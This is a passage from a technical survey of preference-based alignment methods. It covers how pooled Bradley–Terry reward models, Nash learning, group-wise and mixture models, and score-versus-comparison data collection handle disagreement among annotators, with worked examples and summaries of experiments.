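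| Users | Share | Utility with grant information | Utility without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, the answer with the grant information wins 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.993 = 41.4% of comparisons. The pooled fit scores it 0.35 below the other answer, even though its average utility is higher. If its utility to lower-income users were 20 instead of 5, its average utility would rise to 4 but its win rate only to 41.5%, because these users already choose it almost every time.

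The pooled fit orders options by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That condition fails here. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. They also note that limiting the influence of extreme utilities is sometimes good, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

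Their own method predicts a distribution of scores for each response, for example a mean and a variance, so that a wide distribution can reveal disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted distributions cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without this cautious ranking, the new model preferred the harmful response on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, more often than the ordinary one, so the gain came from avoiding disputed responses. The method treats the scores of two responses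 as independent, which is doubtful when the same person judges both.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the cost of disagreement as distortion, with utilities now averaged over people instead of questions. In their model, each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\bigr).$$

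Here β measures how closely choices follow utility. (It is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.) When β is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time.

Suppose each person makes one comparison and the number of people is unlimited. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

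which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones:

- About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0.
- The other 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1.

With β = 5 and group sizes of 19.9% and 80.1%, the population splits exactly 50–50 on every pair of responses. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, which is 2.48 times the 0.080 of each other response. But the data don't distinguish it from the others, so a method is unlikely to find it when there are many responses. Replacing 0.1 with smaller values and adjusting the group sizes to match brings the ratio up to 2.53.

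The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. One person with a utility gap of 1 adds 0.493 to an even win rate, while ten people with gaps of 0.1 add 0.122 each, or 1.22 in total. Mild preferences therefore count about two and a half times as much per unit of utility. Even so, the problem is much less severe with noise, because the bound depends only on β, whereas the unavoidable distortion in the previous section's noiseless results grew with the number of strategies.

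Standard reward learning can do worse than this minimum. If training can move the model any distance from the reference model, it chooses the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.42 when β is 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum.

Limiting the KL divergence from the reference model makes the worst case far more serious. The following example, with β = 5, is adapted from the proof.

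| People | Share | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose Z appears in comparisons 150 times as often as X or Y. Almost all the evidence about X and Y then comes from their rare wins over Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats it 3.2% of the time, so the fit ranks Y above X, even though 71% of people would choose X over Y. This would do no harm if the trained model could produce Z. But if the reference model almost never produces Z, and the limit stops training from changing that, training shifts the model towards Y, which is worth less than a sixth as much as X. Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with β. If the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other, the ratio has no upper bound.

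This failure depends on people comparing responses that the reference model rarely produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the failure for reward learning that clips extreme scores. According to the summary in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), distortion grows at most in proportion to β if both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the reference model. Developers come close to meeting this condition when they collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but may not when they train on a public dataset of other models' responses.

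### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of scoring responses. A policy is a probability distribution over responses. Each policy produces a response, a randomly chosen person compares the two, and a policy's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Training produces a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

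In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. A policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C. The equilibrium is to give each answer one third of the time, because every rival policy wins exactly half its comparisons against it. The equilibrium stays the same when judges compare A with B five times as often as the other pairs, but the pooled fit ranked the answers A, C, B in that case.

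Nash learning also avoids the problem with the misspelled copy. A beats both B and B′ in 60% of comparisons, so the equilibrium is always to answer A. When the limit rules out Z, Nash learning compares X with Y directly and favours X. It doesn't help the lower-income students, though, because the answer without the grant information wins 59% of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, in three steps:

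1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility.
2. For each person, the chance that x beats y exceeds one half by at most β(L u(x) − ℓ u(y)). Here L = ¼ is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope between 0 and β.
3. Averaging this over people and responses shows that L times the equilibrium policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

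The proof works with or without a limit on distance from the reference model, as long as both players and the best policy obey the same limit. The table summarizes the guarantees for β = 5.

| Method | No limit on distance | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Standard reward learning or DPO | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with β |

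Nash learning needs an estimated win rate for every pair of responses, which is harder to obtain than one score per response.

### Worst cases and typical data

We can infer little from these bounds about how much utility would be lost with a typical dataset. The lower bound requires a population so evenly split that every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and many responses that are worth almost nothing to most people. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, even the worst possible choice would have a ratio of at most 2, whatever the value of β.

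Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give some evidence about less extreme cases in *The Sign Estimator*. When they used language models to simulate a panel of people, the results of standard reward learning differed from the population's true average preferences 12% of the time. Their method replaces the logistic loss with a classification loss, which aims to predict which response is preferred but not how strongly. This reduced the rate to 8%. They prove that the method recovers the right order under certain assumptions, but those must exclude cases like the grant example, where the majority preference is the opposite of the average preference.

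Real losses could also be larger than the bounds suggest, because Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same β, that one person's utility of 1 is worth as much as another's, and that training can find the best policy separately for each question. The previous section showed how much can go wrong when the last assumption fails and a model has to trade one question off against another.

### Guarantees for groups

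A model that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the Nash guarantee to any list of groups that a developer names in advance, such as age groups or occupations. With one comparison per person, their algorithm, GLHF, approaches the same distortion bound in every group at once. The benchmark for each group is the best single policy for that group.

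The difficulty is that groups overlap. A 30-year-old nurse belongs to an age group and an occupational group that might favour different answers, but the nurse can receive only one. Training a separate model for every combination would split the data into as many as 2^K parts for K groups. GLHF instead keeps one policy and one weight per group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights of all that user's groups. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with K, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

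The guarantee becomes much stronger when a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, since the distortion then approaches 1. In the grant example, a chatbot that knew which income group each student belonged to could learn to give each group the answer it prefers.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured the result on other people's ratings. They also tested it on a synthetic dataset in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played different people rating six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group.

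| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These comparisons contained no noise. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so the results are much better than the theory guarantees. With β = 4, GLHF's distortion on the coffee data was 1.09, against a bound of 2.07. Choosing among the four coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that ignored groups. Those methods raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

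The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and some of these groups had tastes that differed from the average, which favours a method that uses groups. Both tests also had only one question and a handful of options, whereas a language model's output is open-ended.

### Hidden types of annotator

Often nobody knows which groups matter, or the dataset doesn't record who belongs to them. The learner then has to infer annotator types from the answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough for this, even with infinitely many people.

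The proof uses two equally large camps with opposite tastes. Suppose a long, a medium and a short answer have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for one camp, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Votes on each pair then split 50–50, just as they would if everyone found all three answers equally good. Asking each person to choose the best of the three distinguishes the two cases.

| Population | Any pair | Long | Medium | Short |
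|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each camp usually picks its own extreme, so few people choose the medium answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the related question of whether a split vote comes from lasting differences between people or from judgments, such as ties, that a forced choice hides.

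Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier theorem from econometrics that a single choice from each person among three or more options is enough to determine the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that utilities are linear in known features, that the options' features vary enough, and that people's tastes are independent of the options they see. Many varied pairwise comparisons from each person would also work, but each person would have to answer at least as many questions as there are features, and a realistic reward model has a great many.

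To find the types in practice, their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training one language model per type. They tested it on simulated people who chose phrases that fit their personalities. Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite tastes, and each person made one choice. The table shows how often the best model for each type predicted that type's preferences.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
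|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible with known types. It fell slightly for type 3. Part of the gain may come from more data, since picking the best of three implies two comparisons rather than one.

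When a new user's type is unknown, the system still needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues choose one that aims to minimize the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is how much less reward it gets from the shared policy than it would from its own best model. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

### Mixtures of Plackett–Luce models

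In a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models, each person belongs to one of k types, and each type has its own score for every option. If the options have no known features, telling the types apart requires longer rankings. Zhao and Xia studied which partial orders make the scores and each type's share of the population identifiable.

Suppose the data contain lists of people's top l₁ options, rankings of l₂ options at a time, or both. If there are only top-l₁ lists, l₂ is 1. A mixture of k types is not identifiable if l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1, so the total must be at least 4 for two types and 6 for three. The table shows the results for two types and four or more options.

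| Data | l₁ + l₂ | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0 + 2 | No |
| Rankings of three options at a time | 0 + 3 | No |
| Top-two lists | 2 + 1 | No |
| Top-two lists and pairs | 2 + 2 | Yes |
| Top-three lists | 3 + 1 | Yes |
| Rankings of four options at a time | 0 + 4 | Yes |

Choosing the best option from sets of two, three and four gives the same information as top-two lists and pairs, so people don't have to rank anything. For example, the chance that restaurant 1 comes first and restaurant 2 second equals the chance that restaurant 2 is the best of restaurants 2, 3 and 4, minus the chance that it is the best of all four. With the worths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 used earlier, this is 0.222 − 0.2 = 0.022.

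Choices among three options were enough for Chidambaram and colleagues because known features link the options' scores, so each new set of three gives more information about the same tastes. Zhao and Xia let each option's score vary freely. Their standard is also stricter, because it rules out even one pair of different mixtures that produce the same data. Their counterexamples are unusual mixtures in which all options but one have equal scores, so rankings of three might still work for most mixtures. They left open which data are always sufficient for three or more types.

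For a population with two types of people, one method estimates each type's scores and share of the population by finding values that reproduce how often selected reports, such as each possible top-two list, appear in the data. The estimates converge to the right answer as the amount of data grows, and on large datasets the method ran much faster than expectation–maximization.

Gölz and colleagues showed that with two or more comparisons per person, a method could in principle detect the small group with strong preferences and choose the response that is best on average. But if the example is changed slightly, that response loses to every other one by majority vote. Any method that gives a response with such losses no more than an equal share of the probability among the responses still has a distortion of at least 2.53 when β is 5. Both the Borda count and Nash learning meet this condition,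 so collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't improve their worst-case guarantees.

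## When to ask for comparisons and when to ask for scores

Scores would supply much of the information that comparisons leave out, but only if people can give them reliably. Two judges who like answer A equally might score it 60 and 85 out of 100 because one is a harsher marker. With a limited budget, the choice between comparisons and scores depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is and how long it takes to give.

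### Are people worse at scoring?

Scores contain more information than a ranking, because you can work out the ranking from the scores but not the reverse. Asking for scores would therefore never be worse than asking for comparisons if people compared two options by scoring each one and checking which number is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people do this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

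Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks with 100 workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for each item or to say which item in each pair had the higher number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure error the same way for both groups. The table gives the revised figures they published in 2015. Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so for those tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

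| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
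| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare options by scoring them first. But the difference was large only for circles and piano notes, and with about 50 workers per version, gaps of two to four points could easily be chance. The times are for a whole task, and the comparison version may have needed fewer answers because it grouped the items into pairs. If so, it saved less time per answer than it appears to.

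Some of the noise in scores comes from differences between judges, and we can remove it by having the same judge score both items. Suppose each judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and judges' overall harshness varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. If different judges score A and B, the error in each score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8. If the same judge scores both, the harshness cancels when we subtract one score from the other, which leaves only the random errors with their standard deviation of 1.

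### Where the crossover lies

Suppose n judgments cover d options. If judges give scores, each option gets n/d of them. When a score's random error has standard deviation σ_c, the average score has a squared error of

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

Shah and colleagues proved that when comparisons cover all pairs equally, the squared error per option is proportional to d/n, the number of options divided by the number of judgments, as it is for scores. A larger study therefore doesn't favour either comparisons or scores, and the choice between them depends on the noise.

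The proof in the 2014 paper doesn't determine how noisy scores must be before comparisons become the better choice. With utilities between −1 and 1 and comparison noise of 1, its constants guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when the noise in the scores is above 100, and for scores only when that noise is below 0.004.

We can calculate the crossover for a specific case from the large-sample variance. Suppose we can collect 300 judgments, either as 100 scores of each carpet answer or as 100 comparisons of each pair. Comparisons follow the Thurstone model, in which the judge's impression of each answer has an error with standard deviation τ = 1. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated gap between two answers, and how noisy scores can be before they do worse than comparisons.

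| True utilities of A, B and C | Error with comparisons | Scores are better if σ_c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.50 | 3.54 |

In the last row, even the closest pairs have the same winner 98% of the time, so comparisons provide little information about the size of the gaps. Scores are therefore better unless they are very noisy. The number of options matters much less, since the crossover only rises from 1.02 to 1.25 with very many equally good options.

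The crossover also depends on how long each judgment takes. If a score takes twice as long as a comparison, raters can give only half as many scores as comparisons in the same time, and the middle row's crossover falls from 1.23 to 0.87. But if raters spend most of their time reading page-long answers, a comparison takes about twice as long as a score, and the crossover rises to 1.74. The Mechanical Turk tasks mostly used short items, so their timings may not apply to language-model responses.

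The error rates from those tasks give a rough idea of real noise levels. If all the pairs in a task had the same gap, scores would be about 1.6 times as noisy as the impressions behind the comparisons for circles, and about 1.5 times as noisy for piano notes. For ages, distances and spelling, the ratio would be between 1.1 and 1.3, close to the crossover.

Shah and colleagues also fitted models to the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time and compared the estimates with the truth. In each cell, the first figure is for comparisons and the second for scores.

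| Task | Squared error per item | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358, 0.350 | 0.277, 0.129 |
| Distance | 0.168, 0.330 | 0.547, 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444, 0.508 | 0.513, 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks, but they clearly reduced the squared error only for distances, and that result is doubtful. If a single worker's scores misorder 20% of pairs, Kendall's τ should be about 0.6, and combining five workers should raise it, yet the value in the table is 0.085. The 2014 paper gave this error rate as 46%, which would imply a τ of about 0.08. The revision seems to have corrected the error rates but not these estimates.

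If only the ranking matters, another advantage of comparisons is that the analysis can be very simple. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that sorting options by their number of wins is as accurate as any method can be, up to a constant factor.

### Which pairs to compare

A plan for collecting comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each option and a line for each pair that judges will compare. The shape of this graph affects the accuracy of the scores. In a chain of ten options, where judges compare only neighbours, the estimated gap between options 1 and 10 is the sum of nine smaller gaps and includes all their errors. If judges compare every pair, they compare options 1 and 10 directly, and each of the other eight options also provides an indirect comparison between them.

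The next table applies the Bradley–Terry model to ten equally good options and 900 comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs in each plan.

| Plan | Pairs compared | Typical error in a gap | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Star (one option against each of the others) | 9 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
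| Chain | 9 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The star and the chain use the same number of pairs, but in the star no option is more than two steps from any other. The two joined groups do badly despite having 21 pairs, because only one of those pairs compares an option in one group with an option in the other. To match the accuracy of comparing every pair, a chain of d options needs (d + 1)/3 times as many comparisons. That is 3.7 times as many for ten options and 34 times for a hundred.

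With thousands of options, comparing every pair is impractical and unnecessary. Shah and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that form an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, which gives the same error as using every pair, up to a constant factor. Comparing each option with a few others chosen at random usually produces an expander. For a thousand options with ten partners each, this requires about 5,000 pairs instead of 499,500.

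Real workers gave similar results. The researchers recruited 140 people for each of three tasks (circles, ages and distances) and randomly assigned each person to one of five comparison plans. Comparing every pair generally gave the lowest error, and the chain gave the highest.

Judges could also pick the best of several options at a time. For a small fixed number of options per question, this changes the error only by a constant factor. More options make the choice harder, and the paper cites a recommendation to show no more than seven.

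### Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

These plans all fix the pairs in advance, whereas an adaptive method saves comparisons by using the answers so far to choose the next pair. The saving is easiest to see when judges never make mistakes. Even then, a fixed plan must include every pair to guarantee a full ranking, because only a direct comparison can order two options that are next to each other in the true ranking, and nobody knows beforehand which options those are. Merge sort, a standard adaptive method, builds sorted lists and merges them by repeatedly comparing the top remaining item of each.

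| Options | Fixed plan | Merge sort, at most | Finding only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 999 |

With noisy judges, we can save comparisons by avoiding those with obvious results. Suppose the ten options have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Most pairs are so unequal that the result is nearly certain and adds almost no information. Spreading the 900 comparisons equally over all pairs gives a typical error of about 0.6 in the estimated gap between neighbouring options, while using them only on neighbouring pairs gives about 0.3. Comparing only neighbours, which is the worst plan for equal options, is therefore the better plan here, as long as the chain follows the true order. An adaptive method can approximate this plan by starting with a few comparisons across all the options, fitting rough scores, and then concentrating on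 pairs with similar scores.

When comparisons are chosen adaptively, options no longer face similar opponents, so counting wins can give the wrong ranking, and the researcher has to fit a model instead. As an earlier example showed, comparing A with B and then the winner with C biases the fitted scores when all of a judge's answers come from one hidden ranking. Sending each comparison to a different judge avoids this bias.

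### Asking what an improvement is worth

A judge can also compare two answers and put a number on the difference. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparing answers to the same question can't always identify the best model, asked people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money gives all questions a common scale, because an improvement worth $5 should matter as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

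Five annotators labelled more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They estimated that stating how much better one response was made each label 6–10% slower than a plain comparison. If each label takes 8% longer, a fixed budget buys about 7% fewer labels. A number that exactly reported the judge's perceived difference would be worth at least 1.33 plain comparisons, by the formula used earlier for graded answers. The extra time would therefore be worthwhile if people could report that number accurately.

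There are reasons to doubt that annotators can reliably state their willingness to pay. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators didn't pay anything, and on a small set of pairs that several of them labelled, agreement was only about 67%. Sunstein (2026) warns in *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay* that behavioural biases and a lack of information can distort willingness to pay even for ordinary goods. To make the amounts comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation, which assumes that improvements matter equally to all annotators on average.

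Their training method, CDPO (cardinal DPO), applies a squared loss to the usual difference of log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)) - w\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where w is the standardized amount. IPO uses the same kind of loss with one target gap for every pair. If three people would pay 1 for A over B and a fourth would pay 5 for B over A, the best gap is the average, (3 × 1 − 5)/4 = −0.5, so CDPO favours B. Bradley–Terry would ignore the amounts and favour A by 1.10.

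The first experiment tested whether these amounts predict which of two models a person prefers overall. The models differed on only three questions, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. Across 401 cases, CDPO chose the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information, although the researchers had tried several designs and expanded this one after a promising pilot.

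In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the human. It gave CDPO the exact utility gap for each pair, but told DPO only which item had the higher utility. CDPO achieved about 50% more reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. These results show how much exact gaps help, but the experiment didn't test human estimates.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human labels. The first four rows of the table show how often each trained model's log-ratios favoured the preferred response.

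| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as one would hope if it trades small improvements for larger ones. But both methods were close to guessing on the full set. Both Arena-Hard win rates were also very low, and they differed by only about one and a half standard errors on the benchmark's 500 questions. The results also changed a lot with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of held-out pairs and DPO in 50%, but at β = 0.25 both did so in only 34%, which is worse than chance.

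Whitfill and Slocum also report that CDPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO. Only CDPO trains on amounts, so this mainly shows that the amounts aren't pure noise. A weaker argument of theirs is that the amounts are evidence against Bradley–Terry because they don't follow a logistic distribution. In that model, the logistic distribution describes the noise in judging one pair, not how true gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

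### Combining comparisons with ratings

Many datasets already contain both kinds of feedback. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 rated every response, and developers turned the ratings into pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents two main ways to use ratings and comparisons together. Let Δh be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and let g be the winner's rating minus the loser's.

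The first method, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward in the DPO objective with weight β/β₁. Solving for the reward as in DPO then gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\Delta h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the margin loss from *Llama 2*, with the rating gap as the margin. A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. The second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a separate measurement of the same utility gap, with Gaussian noise of variance V:

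$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta h) + \frac{(g - \beta\,\Delta h)^2}{2V}\Bigr].$$

A smaller V means more trust. When a pair has no ratings, the developer leaves out its second term, which isn't possible with RDPO.

The settings determine what happens when the ratings are wrong. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. The next table shows the gap each loss would fit, first if A's rating is 1 point higher than B's, and then if someone has swapped the two ratings by mistake.

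| Method | Correct ratings | Swapped ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no ratings | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| RDPO, β₁ = β | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| RDPO, β₁ = β/4 | 5.10 | −2.90 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 100 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1/100 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

When trust in the ratings is high, the swapped ratings outweigh the comparisons and put B ahead. Lowering that trust reduces the damage but also makes correct ratings contribute less. RDPO adds the rating gap to the gap that the comparisons already show, so even correct ratings make the total gap larger. The effect is similar to reducing β, which lets the trained model move further from the reference model.

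Viano and colleagues proved that RDPO's error bound is about as good as the better of the bounds for comparisons alone and ratings alone. The guarantee requires setting β₁ according to how accurate the ratings are, which a developer seldom knows. Their bound for comparisons alone grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, probably because of the difficulty with large gaps shown in the last row of the crossover table.

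The experiments trained Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO was the best of nine methods in three of the six tests, and second or third in the others. The researchers also corrupted the ratings in several ways:

- When they swapped the ratings of 10% or 30% of pairs, RDPO's win rate fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. (β was 0.1, so these are the two RDPO settings in the table above.)
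- When they added random noise to the ratings, the two settings did about equally well at low noise, and β₁ = 1/10 did better at high noise.
- When they removed half the ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO.

The methods are quite sensitive to tuning. Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.1% before training. RDPO raised it to 23.4% with β₁ = 1/10 but lowered it to 11.7% with β₁ = 1, and ML-RDPO's results ranged from 2.4% to 23.5%. Low trust in the ratings was not a safe default in practice, even though it limits the harm from bad ratings in theory. The best setting also changed with model size, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did best with β₁ = 0.005. All the ratings came from GPT-4. Random swaps and noise are easier to handle than consistent biases, such as always favouring long answers.

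Other methods use the ratings differently. RPO (2024) is a soft-label loss that uses the rating gap to set the probability that the winner is better. If the ratings contradict the comparison, it trains the model towards the higher-rated response. MAPPO (2025), as Viano and colleagues describe it, multiplies β for the losing response by the rating gap. Swapped ratings would make this factor negative and train the model to produce the losing response more often, unless the developer prevents it. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method avoids the problem of scale. They also propose the Pearson distance correlation, which measures whether a model has learned the sizes of utility differences, separately from whether it ranks options correctly.

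### Matching the data to the purpose

How much scores add to comparisons depends on what the model is for. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analysed human annotations in HelpSteer3 and found that knowing an annotator's score, rather than just which response they preferred, helped only modestly in predicting the majority's choice. This is unsurprising, because the majority's choice also shows only which response is preferred, not by how much. The analysis doesn't measure how much scores would help with trade-offs between questions, where the strength of each preference matters most.

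Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known answers before choosing which to use. When no answers are known, as with most language-model responses, a researcher can ask the same people again later and measure how consistent they are, although this won't reveal biases that stay the same. The table gives starting points for such a trial.

| Data | Annotator noise | Cost | Best use |
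|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Suitable when people use scales differently or their standards drift | Low for short items, but long answers need two readings per judgment | Ranking options of similar quality |
| Adaptive comparisons | The same, but early mistakes can misdirect later questions | Far fewer comparisons when there are many options | Finding the best options in a large set |
| Graded comparisons | Suitable when people use the grades in similar ways | One extra choice per pair | Separating clear preferences from slight ones |
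| Scores for single options | Need noise below about 1.2 times that of comparisons when options are close, but can be much noisier when they are far apart | Tasks took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long on Mechanical Turk | Measuring large gaps or absolute quality |
| Willingness to pay | About 67% agreement between annotators in the one large dataset | 6–10% slower than comparisons, by annotators' estimates | Trade-offs between different questions |
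| Comparisons with some ratings | Tolerates random rating errors if the trust setting is right | Depends on how many pairs need ratings, plus tuning | Datasets that already contain ratings of known quality |
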